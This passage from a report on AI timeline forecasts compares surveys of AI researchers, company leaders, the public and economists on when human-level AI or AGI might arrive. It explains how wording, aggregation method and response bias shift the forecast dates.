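Across all four groups, the median date for a 50% chance was 2040. The mean was 2081, because a few respondents chose years centuries away and nobody could offset them by choosing a year in the past. The median therefore describes the typical respondent better.

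Few respondents ruled HLMI out. Seven people (4.1%) said its chance would never reach 50%, and 28 (16.5%) said it would never reach 90%. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out when they calculated the medians. Counting each "never" as later than any year would have changed the overall 50% date little, but would have moved the overall 90% date beyond 2075. An earlier item on the same form asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, and 17.8% of respondents ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Some of them must also have given a year by which HLMI was as likely as not. They may have meant that no single method would be enough, or they may have filled in the form quickly. Firm sceptics therefore made up somewhere between 4% and 18% of this sample.

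### The AI Impacts surveys

The largest series of surveys about timelines comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is the main account of the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published it in October 2025.

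These surveys use the stricter definition of HLMI, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents set aside tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. They also assume that science continues without major disruption, and consider only whether the machines are feasible, not whether anyone adopts them.

Other respondents answer a question about the full automation of labor, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In every survey, researchers have placed this more than sixty years after the event in the first question, although the two sound almost the same.

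Grace and colleagues combine the answers in three steps:

1. Each respondent gives three points on a timeline. Half of them state the chance of HLMI by three fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The other half state how many years it will take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.
2. The researchers fit a smooth curve, the cumulative form of a gamma distribution, to each person's three points.
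3. They average all the curves, and the year in which the average crosses 50% is the headline date.

The headline date is the year when the average of respondents' probabilities reaches 50%, not the typical respondent's own 50% date. If one of two respondents gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2047 and the other gives it 10%, the headline date is 2047, although neither thinks the chance by then is 50%. The gamma curve fitted to each respondent's answers also always approaches 100% eventually, even if the respondent thinks HLMI may never arrive and gives low probabilities for the next fifty years. These surveys are therefore poor evidence of how many researchers think HLMI will never come, though they are good evidence of how soon researchers expect it.

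In 2016, 352 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences, answered a survey, a response rate of 21%. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061 and a 50% chance of full automation of labor by 2136.

Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a follow-up in late 2019. They changed the definition, asking when machines would collectively be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. About 17% of the researchers they invited took part, and 296 gave forecasts. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2060. AI Impacts (2022) warns in *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* that the new wording makes much of the 2019 data hard to compare with its own surveys. The 2019 question appears to describe an easier achievement than the 2016 one,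 so the date should have been earlier if researchers' expectations had stayed the same.

Unlike the other surveys, the 2019 survey included some of the people who had answered in 2016. When a new sample gives a different date, researchers may have changed their minds, or different researchers may have replied. Asking the same people again separates these explanations. Among those who answered both times, the combined 50% date moved from 2062 in 2016 to 2076 in 2019. The group was small and the change was not statistically significant, so it does not show that they had grown more sceptical, but there is also no sign that three years of progress had made them expect HLMI sooner.

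In the summer of 2022, 738 NeurIPS and ICML authors replied to the AI Impacts survey, a 17% response rate. Their combined forecast for HLMI had barely changed either. It was 2060, one year earlier than in the 2016 survey. Their forecast for full automation of labor had moved later, to 2164.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey, and a 10% chance by 2027. The 50% date for full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier, to 2116, with a 10% chance by 2037. About 15% of the researchers invited took part, or 2,778 people, of whom 1,714 answered the question about HLMI and 774 answered the one about full automation.

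Most of the shift in the HLMI date seems to be a real change of opinion, although the 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two. Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the four new venues held similar opinions to those from NeurIPS and ICML. They also tested the change in the date among respondents who had received fixed probabilities and found that it was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001).

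Expectations about particular tasks changed much less. In both years, AI Impacts asked researchers about the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good high school history essay. The expected date moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, and the average move was one year. Many of these tasks were already expected within a few years, so their dates had less room to move than a date in 2060. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts has included since 2016, 15 had later expected dates in 2023 than in 2016.

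Grace and colleagues also made a less direct estimate by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it, then projecting the same rate forward. The median projection was 19 years, or about 2042, which is close to the 24 years from the HLMI question and far below the 93 years for full automation. The projection assumes steady progress, but 60% of respondents said that their area had moved faster in the second half of their time in it, and only 17% said the first half. Correcting for this would make the projected date earlier. But the last part of the distance may be the hardest, and a researcher who knows one area well may not notice what that area leaves out.

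### From HLMI to superintelligence

Several of these surveys also asked what would follow if HLMI arrived. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI, and a 75% chance within thirty years. The groups disagreed more about this than about the arrival of HLMI. The median thirty-year answer was 90% among people from the AGI conferences and 50% among the most cited authors.

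The AI Impacts respondents answered a similar question about AI that is vastly better than humans at all professions. In 2023 their median probabilities were 10% within two years of high-level machine intelligence and 60% within thirty years, up from 50% within thirty years in 2016. Grace and colleagues also asked whether the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do nearly all research, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years, was broadly correct. The median answer in both 2022 and 2023 was "even chance".

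Researchers' answers in 2023 imply at least a 30% chance of superintelligence by 2077, because they gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and superintelligence a 60% chance of following within thirty years. The exact number is unreliable, since the calculation mixes an average with a median and assumes that the 60% applies whenever HLMI arrives. But the estimate is hard to reconcile with the idea that most of the field regards superintelligence as fantasy.

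### Surveys since 2023

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The subtitle of the summary, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that the move towards earlier dates did not reverse after 2023. At least one of the survey's forecasts has already proved too late. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports a median of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list, but OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

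AI Impacts lists no later survey in its series. Other groups have surveyed AI researchers since 2023, but mostly about different topics. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) has the largest sample and examines whether the public debate about AI reflects what researchers think. According to Tech Brew (2025), 4,260 people responded in the summer of 2024, and 54% of them said that AI has more benefits than risks, while 9% said the reverse. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Neither result is strong evidence of when researchers expect AGI. A researcher might want a slowdown because she expects AGI in three years, or because she dislikes how present systems are affecting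 schools.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, asked survey respondents about methods for reaching AGI instead of arrival dates. Its presidential panel on the future of AI research reported the results in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

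This figure comes from a question about whether AGI is possible with present methods. A respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still expect a new method within five years, though journalists and critics sometimes quote the figure as though three-quarters of AI researchers thought AGI was far off. The result is compatible with the 2047 date from AI Impacts, which leaves more than twenty years for new ideas. It is harder to reconcile with a forecast that larger versions of the same systems will lead to AGI within two or three years.

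It is also unclear what "present approaches" now covers. In its November 2026 report, Stanford's AI100 panel concluded that scaling (building systems with ever more data and computing power) had driven the main advances of the previous five years but was running into limits on both. It said the frontier was therefore shifting towards reasoning and towards computing power that a model uses while it works on an answer. Someone who told AAAI that scaling would not be enough might see this shift as support for their view, while others might see the new systems as the same approach with an addition, so both could claim to have been right if those systems lead to AGI.

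The AI100 panel is a committee rather than a survey, so it has no median forecast to report. Smith lists twelve main conclusions, none of which mentions AGI or gives a date for human-level AI. The last comes closest to a forecast, noting that few people predicted five years ago where AI would be today and that the next five years should be just as surprising if the pace continues. The panel thus treats past forecasts as too unreliable to justify confidence about even the next five years.

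### The dates side by side

The table compares each survey's 50% date with the window from 2076 to 2126, which is fifty to a hundred years from now.

| Survey | Respondents (response rate) | Event | 50% date | Position | Age in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 (unknown) | Computers with adult human-level intelligence | 2022, if the figures are head counts | Already past | 54 years |
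| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 (31%) | Machines do most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 | Before the window | 13–14 years |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 (21%) | HLMI | 2061 | Before | 10 years |
| | | Full automation of labor | 2136 | After | |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 (about 17%) | Machines do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker | 2060 | Before | 7 years |
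| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 (17%) | HLMI | 2060 | Before | 4 years |
| | | Full automation of labor | 2164 | After | |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | HLMI | 2047 | Before | 3 years |
| | | Full automation of labor | 2116 | Inside | |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 | AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 | Before; OpenAI published a solution in 2026 | 2 years |
| AAAI, published 2025 | 475 | Scaling present approaches produces AGI | No date; 76% thought it unlikely | – | Under 2 years |

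In every survey since 2012 that asked about tasks or professions, AI researchers as a group gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2076, which is within fifty years of today. The question about full automation produced one date before 2076 and two after it. A few of the other figures are also before 2076, but the mean in Müller and Bostrom's survey is 2081. The people whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed a second time gave a date of 2076.

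The AI Impacts surveys do not fit the common joke that AGI is always 25 years away, though Müller and Bostrom observe that predictions tend to cluster around that distance whenever one asks. The expected wait for HLMI was 45 years in 2016, 38 years in 2022 and 24 years in 2023. The expected date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, which is what one would see if progress had matched expectations, and then moved earlier in 2023.

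The age of a survey's answers matters more than it used to. The combined forecast in the AI Impacts surveys barely changed for six years, then moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047, in the roughly fifteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2023 answers are now more than twice as old as the 2022 answers were when that happened. They predate the first reasoning models and were collected well before AI began to prove famous conjectures. Todd found that AI experts had underestimated most of the progress of the past 18 months, so a survey today would probably produce a date earlier than 2047, though nobody can tell from the old answers how much earlier.

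## How the answer depends on who is asked and how

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. The 69-year gap between these nearly equivalent questions is about five times as large as the shift in the tasks date after the year ChatGPT was released. Much of the gap looks like a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content. A survey's date can also move by decades depending on the form of the answer, how the answers are combined, and who is asked.

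### Every task or every occupation

An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do everything a surgeon does, better and more cheaply, could do a surgeon's job. The predicted date for automating every occupation should therefore be about the same as the date for every task, or earlier. Differences between the respondents are unlikely to explain the gap between the two dates, because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random.

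Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations, but they mention two differences between the questionnaires. They told only the people asked about tasks to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so anyone who feared a long war or a collapse had a reason to give a later date for occupations. They also had the people asked about occupations consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated, before asking them about all occupations. Thinking about the job that is hardest to automate may make full automation seem more remote. People most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers) or the sciences (77), so many may have been thinking of work like their own.

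80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have pictured people keeping some jobs that machines could do better, although the definition included an instruction to ignore this. It also suggests they may not have thought carefully.

Answers about single jobs show that the difficulty of automating the last and hardest occupation doesn't fully explain the gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations. According to 80,000 Hours, the median respondent gave AI only a 10% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2043. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that in the raw answers about tasks, the median chance of machines doing *every* task by 2043 is 30%. These answers cannot both be right, since the tasks include those of AI researchers. Perhaps respondents take "task" to mean a self-contained exercise, like a benchmark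 question, and "occupation" to mean the work of a colleague who handles whatever comes up.

Grace and colleagues accept that framing effects count against the accuracy of their results. If a seemingly unimportant change of wording changes the answers a lot, the combined answer to any one wording is unreliable. They cite an extreme case from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. Some critics conclude that nobody should cite the survey's dates.

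A survey can be a poor guide to the date and still show how opinion is changing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by the research organisation RAND, notes that the tasks date and the occupations date both moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, and it treats the direction as robust but not the exact years. A bias caused by wording should affect both surveys in roughly the same way, so it largely cancels out when they are compared. Between 2016 and 2022, however, the tasks date moved one year earlier while the occupations date moved 28 years later.

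Readers mostly hear about the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and one also gave the later date, for occupations.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

Half of the respondents were given fixed probabilities and named the years, and the other half were given fixed periods (10, 20 and 40 years in the question about every task) and named the probabilities. If people had a settled timeline in mind, both methods would produce the same curve of probability over time.

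They did not. Grace and colleagues found that people who named years gave machines an even chance of doing every task within 17 years, or by 2040. People who named probabilities put the same point 34 years away, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups. The same pattern appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and it is visible in the raw medians for the question about tasks:

| Time from 2023 | People who named years | People who named probabilities |
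|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10% | – |
| 10 years | – | 10% |
| 20 years | 50% | 30% |
| 40 years | – | 50% |
| 50 years | 90% | – |

The effect also appears with events that are easier to imagine. Adamczewski examined the answers about retail salespeople and found that the median respondent who gave probabilities put the chance of automation by 2043 at 50%. Among those who gave years, about 85% expected the chance to reach 50% by then or sooner.

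One possible reason is that asking for the year when the chance reaches 90% suggests that it will get there. A respondent who doubts this has to type "never" into a box meant for a number, whereas someone asked for the chance within ten years can easily write zero. This matters when comparing surveys, because Müller and Bostrom got their date of 2040 by asking everyone to name years, the format that tends to produce earlier answers, and by using a definition that is easier to meet.

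Both 2023 dates were earlier than the combined date from 2022, so the shift in opinion that year was large enough to show up under either framing of the question.

### From three answers to one curve

Suppose three forecasters expect AGI in 2035, 2045 and 2300. The median is 2045. The mean is (2035 + 2045 + 2300)/3, or about 2127, which is more than 80 years from any of their forecasts. If the third forecaster changes her answer to 3000, the mean rises to 2360 and the median stays at 2045.

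The problem is much worse in real data because some people answer "never", which Grace and colleagues entered as 100 million years. The median estimate of the time until there is a 50% chance of automating every occupation was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years.

They avoid this by averaging probabilities instead of years. The gamma curve F_i that they fit to respondent *i*'s three points is the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

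Σ (p − F_i(t))²

Here *p* is the probability at each point and *t* is the number of years. The combined forecast is the average of all *N* curves:

F(t) = (1/N) Σ F_i(t)

In the example, the three forecasters might give AGI an 80%, 50% and 1% chance of arriving by 2045. The average is about 44%, so the combined curve would probably cross 50% a few years later. Changing the third forecaster's date from 2300 to 3000 would hardly affect this, since her probability for 2045 is already close to zero. But until her curve starts to rise, the average cannot exceed 67%, even if the other two are certain.

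Adamczewski, who develops software for probability forecasts, tested each step of this method. A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it can match any two of a respondent's points but usually not all three. A poor fit tends to match two points and miss the third. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it a 99.98% chance. Adamczewski judged more than 15% of the fits to be extremely poor. But replacing them with flexible curves that pass through all three points barely changed the combined result, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

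Two other choices made a large difference. Adamczewski took the median of the curves at each year instead of the mean, and he pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, giving each question equal weight.

| Questions | How the curves are combined | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
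| Both together | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The 50% date for occupations is 2110 in Adamczewski's calculation and 2116 in the published paper.)

The year 2843 comes from the same limit as in the example. For 2080 and 2100, the answers about occupations form two large clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. The mean cannot reach 80% while more than a fifth of the curves stay near 0%. The median passes 80% much sooner because it doesn't depend on how low the lowest curves are. The median also makes the group look more certain than its members' disagreement warrants.

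Another method takes the geometric mean of the odds instead of averaging the probabilities, which gives more weight to confident forecasts. If two people give an event chances of 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and this method gives 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average falls only to about 5%, but this method gives 1%. The method fails on the survey data because many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and a single answer of 0% makes the combined forecast 0%.

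Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean, and moderate confidence that the two questions should be pooled. Pooling produces one headline date and stops people from picking the one they like. But if wording shifts the answers by 69 years, the pooled date of 2073 depends on how much weight each wording receives, and it doesn't answer either question as asked. He acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion on the matter "undefined or unstable". He is most confident that the results should show how far apart the respondents are. In the pooled results, the middle half of respondents gave full automation a 1% to 60% chance by 2048 and a 25% to 100% chance by 2103.

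AI Impacts planned to use Adamczewski's code for its later surveys. A date from one of those surveys can be compared with the 2047 date only if both surveys combined answers in the same way.

### One poll, two headlines

In March 2016 AAAI sent a one-question poll to 193 of its Fellows, who are researchers with a long record of important work. It did so on behalf of Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when we would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results for the 80 Fellows (41%) who replied:

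| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Within a decade | 0% |
| Ten to 25 years away | 7.5% |
| Over 25 years away | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni defined the foreseeable horizon as the next 25 years, and 92% of the Fellows placed superintelligence beyond it. He wrote in his article that experts do not consider superintelligence a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied that November in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the headline could just as well have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. They also pointed out that Etzioni had asked only about timing, not danger. Müller and Bostrom had asked the most cited AI authors about danger, and more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15%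 chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, but he and Dafoe argued that a distant threat can still deserve attention now, as climate change does.

In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow's insult to Bostrom and defended the poll as unique data on the subject. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work but did not explain how a question about dates could measure concern.

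Dafoe and Russell were right about that, though "inevitable" is also too strong for people who had only picked a time period. The bigger problem is that the most popular answer, "more than 25 years", covers too wide a range. A Fellow who gave superintelligence a 45% chance by 2041 could reasonably choose it, and so could one who expected superintelligence in the year 2600. BioEdge (2025) quotes a Fellow with the longer view as saying, "Centuries most likely. But not never." We can therefore learn little from the poll about what Fellows expected over the next fifty to one hundred years. The poll does show that few expected superintelligence by 2041, and that a quarter ruled it out altogether.

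The quarter of Fellows who answered "never" is a much larger share than in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. That survey entered "never" as 100 million years. Among the 875 people who named years for machines doing every task, the mean wait for a 90% chance was 457,000 years, which implies that only about four answered "never". The Fellows were asked about superintelligence, a higher standard than doing every task, and they were a more senior group answering seven years earlier. The form of the question probably matters too. Etzioni offered "never" as one of four choices, while AI Impacts respondents had to think of it themselves. Müller and Bostrom's form also had a "never" box, and a much larger share of their respondents chose "never" than in the AI Impacts survey.

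### Who replies

Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. If those who expect AGI soon were more likely to reply, the published date would be earlier than the one the whole group would have given. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by paying participants $50 for about 15 minutes' work and describing the subject in invitations only as the future of AI progress. But the invitations linked to earlier surveys, so recipients could find out more.

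They then compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, using public information about their careers. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average recipient, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

These differences do not seem to have moved the date very far. Citation counts had no significant effect on forecasts for machines doing every task. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected such machines 11 years earlier than the rest, so a fuller response from Asia might have brought the combined date forward slightly. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when such machines would arrive, which suggests that enthusiasts did not dominate the sample. But the checks cover only public information about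 researchers. Two people with the same job and citation count may still differ in how seriously they take the question, and that could determine which of them replies.

Müller and Bostrom's survey was more obviously unbalanced. About 65% of the people at the AGI conferences replied, compared with about 10% of the Greek association, so the AGI group supplied 42% of all the answers. Because the medians of the four groups were within ten years of each other, the imbalance can't have moved the overall date by more than a few years.

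Selection is strongest when the organisers invite people because of their interest in the danger. In February 2026, attendees of a summit on existential risk answered a survey about AGI, and 59 of them, all leaders or prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields, allowed the organisers to publish their answers. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave it a 25% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033. The latest 50% date anyone gave was 2045, two years before the combined 50% date from the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

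Selection doesn't explain all of this difference. The safety leaders answered more than two years later, after much further progress, and their definition left out the hardest tenth of jobs. But their survey asked about jobs, the wording that produced much later dates from AI Impacts respondents, and it included physical work. Several attendees said their dates would be earlier for computer work alone.

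Selection probably accounts for much of the rest, since people who expect AGI to be distant seldom go into AI safety. People who worry mainly about biased or intrusive systems today are more likely to work in AI ethics, and would probably not attend such a summit. The results also cover only people who were invited, attended, answered and agreed to publication. The attendees' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, while AI researchers in 2023 gave medians of 5% or 10% to similar questions about AI.

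The safety leaders may still be right. They may see something that others miss because they have thought hard about the subject, or they may have started thinking about it because they were already worried. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, so it is good evidence of this community's beliefs but weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think.

### Company leaders

The heads of AI companies choose when to speak, so their forecasts are not a survey sample, and they often leave unclear what they mean by AGI. In January 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, they were saying that it would arrive in two to five years. The RAND report, written early in 2026, describes leaders at frontier laboratories as expecting it within one to four years. Both forecasts point to roughly 2027 to 2030, so the leaders had not pushed their dates back, and that period has not yet begun.

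AI companies have a commercial reason to give early dates. A company that expects to build AGI soon can raise more money and attract better staff than one that expects to need forty years. But investors lose money if they are wrong, and the RAND report therefore treats their informed bets as a kind of evidence that opinions don't provide when the people giving them risk no money. Investment is weaker evidence about AGI than about AI in general, because a data centre can pay for itself by running useful systems that fall well short of human level.

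Access to unreleased models is an advantage in forecasting, but mainly over short periods. A company head may know that the next model can finish a week-long project that the public one cannot, in which case an academic who has seen only the public model will expect too little of the following year. That knowledge is little help in predicting whether an unsolved problem will take five years or thirty. Company leaders' descriptions of what their newest systems can do therefore deserve more weight than their predictions about the last step to AGI. Access does not produce agreement either, as the RAND report observes that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

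Outsiders with access would help separate what the companies know from what they want investors to believe. RAND recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and that funders pay for continuous testing of AI systems outside the companies. It says METR and the British government's AI Security Institute, among others, already do part of this work.

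## What the public, economists and foreign-policy experts expect

When researchers first compared the public with AI specialists, the public expected human-level machines decades sooner than the specialists did, even though members of the public cannot try unreleased models and few of them gain anything by predicting early AGI.

### Two early comparisons

Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, asked three groups when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. This is the older and easier definition of HLMI, which Müller and Bostrom had also used. The median answers were:

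| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 authors from AI conferences | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| 101 robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| 548 readers of a news article | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

(The two dates after 2100 are rough, because the only options beyond that year were "after 2100" and "never".)

The readers' 50% date was 22 years earlier than the AI experts', but the readers were not typical of the public. They found the survey through an article about a program that had just beaten some of the world's best poker players, and chose to take part. The article appeared on The Conversation, a site where 85% of readers have a degree.

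Walsh suspected that Müller and Bostrom's overall date of 2040 was so early because many of their respondents came from AGI conferences. Walsh's experts gave later dates, which fits that suspicion, while the lay readers almost matched 2040. But the most cited AI authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave 2050, so the AGI enthusiasts explain only part of the difference.

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,000 Americans a similar question, about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median respondent gave a 54% chance that such machines would exist by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers using AI Impacts' method, the chance reached 50% in 2026, compared with 2061 for AI researchers surveyed in 2016.

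The answer format doesn't explain this gap, because these respondents gave probabilities, which produces later dates among AI researchers. The definition is a more plausible explanation, since the researchers had been asked about machines that beat people at every task. In GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the chapter on these forecasts, Zhang and Dafoe reply that they got similar results from a 2017 pilot survey that used the researchers' definition. But the definition they quote from the pilot requires only "the intelligence of an average human being", which is a much lower standard.

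The survey of AI researchers that Zhang ran with other colleagues in 2019 is a better test, because its definition was close to the one the public had seen. The researchers' 50% date was 2060, so the two groups' dates were still 34 years apart despite the similar definitions.

Some of the gap may come from people who had no opinion. Someone who answers "fifty-fifty" because she has no idea will look like someone who expects HLMI within ten years in the combined forecast. The middle half of the public's answers for 2028 ran from 30% to 70%, which is roughly what widespread guessing would produce.

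Specialists' forecasts have since moved towards the public's. In 2023 the AI researchers' date was 2047, closer to the date Walsh's lay readers gave (2039) than to the one Walsh's AI experts gave (2061). This doesn't show that the lay readers understood AI better, because people who expect every technology to arrive early will look well informed whenever progress in one speeds up.

### Polls of the public since 2023

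Later polls also find early dates. Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024) report in *What does the public think about AI?* that 55% of Americans expected AI to reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s. This is a share of people, not a probability, but it implies that the typical respondent expected human-level AI before 2040. The share had barely changed from 56% a year earlier, even though 51% of respondents said that AI was developing faster than they had expected.

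The AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey asked a representative sample of US adults, in separate questions, when AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence would arrive. The questions began "If you had to guess, how many years from now", according to *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024). *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports median answers of two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence.

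Few specialists would give those three answers together, because AGI and human-level AI mean nearly the same thing and superintelligence is a higher standard than either. Many respondents had probably never seen the terms and guessed their meaning from the wording. "Artificial general intelligence" doesn't mention humans, so it may have suggested something only slightly more advanced than a chatbot. The medians are good evidence that Americans expected very advanced AI soon, but poor evidence of when they expected any particular level of it.

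Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, avoided such terms. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030, and asked members of the public and several groups of experts how likely each one was:

- With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
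- With moderate progress, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people.
- With rapid progress, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance programmers and paralegals, writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, and can help in any home or factory.

The 401 members of the public gave the rapid scenario, the closest of the three to AGI, an average chance of 18%. Economists gave it 14% and superforecasters 13%. An ability counted only if AI had it as cheaply and reliably as people do.

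The public is still the most inclined to expect rapid progress, but only by a few points. By contrast, Zhang and Dafoe's respondents had given HLMI a 54% chance by 2028. Americans are unlikely to have become so much more sceptical while AI was improving. The rapid scenario is more demanding than the earlier definition and gives people something specific to picture. The samples also differ, since Karger and colleagues recruited the public through an online panel and did not adjust the results to match the whole population.

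Forecasts of how AI will affect society are further removed from forecasts of AGI. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) finds that people in Sweden expect medical advances from AI fairly soon but hold quite varied views about its other effects. Someone could expect AI to improve diagnosis within five years and still think AGI will never arrive.

Polls about whether AI is moving too fast measure what people want. In the AIMS survey, 49% of Americans said it was, and Dupont and colleagues found that only 23% thought trying to build superintelligence was a good idea. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in the summer of 2026, 68% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. It also found that 39% expected AI's effect on the country over ten years to be negative, while 18% expected it to be positive. People could give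 any of these answers regardless of when they expect AGI to arrive.

### Economists

Karger and colleagues designed their study mainly to learn what economists expect. They recruited 69 economists, most of whom work on AI, growth or technological change. They also recruited 52 people from AI companies and AI policy institutes, whom they call AI experts. All the groups forecast US economic growth, first overall and then under each of the three scenarios. The table gives the overall forecasts and those for the rapid-progress scenario.

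| Group | Chance of rapid progress by 2030 (middle half of answers) | Yearly growth in 2045–49 | Yearly growth in 2045–49 after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 7–20% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 5–20% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 5–15% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 5–25% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

On average, economists gave moderate or rapid AI progress a combined 61% chance. Yet the median forecast for economic growth was 2.5% a year for both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, compared with a recent rate of 2.4%. That is slightly higher than most official forecasts, but far from transformative.

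Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If a scenario has a 14% chance and would add one percentage point to growth, it raises the average forecast by only 0.14 points. What needs explaining is why economists think that machines better than people at most tasks would add just one point. (Even that is not trivial. Over 25 years, by Karger and colleagues' calculation, it would make the economy about a quarter larger.)

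Economists most often cited slow adoption in their written reasons. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity measurably, because firms had to reorganise their work around them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the AI researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan likewise expect human and organisational change to determine the pace. Economists also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, falling immigration, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Some thought rapid progress could itself slow growth if it put many people out of work or caused unrest.

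The comparison with electricity may not hold in the rapid scenario, because AI that surpassed most engineers and managers could do much of the work of adopting it, whereas people had to redesign factories around electric motors. But such AI could not repeal regulations or build power stations overnight, so the economists' point about bottlenecks would still apply.

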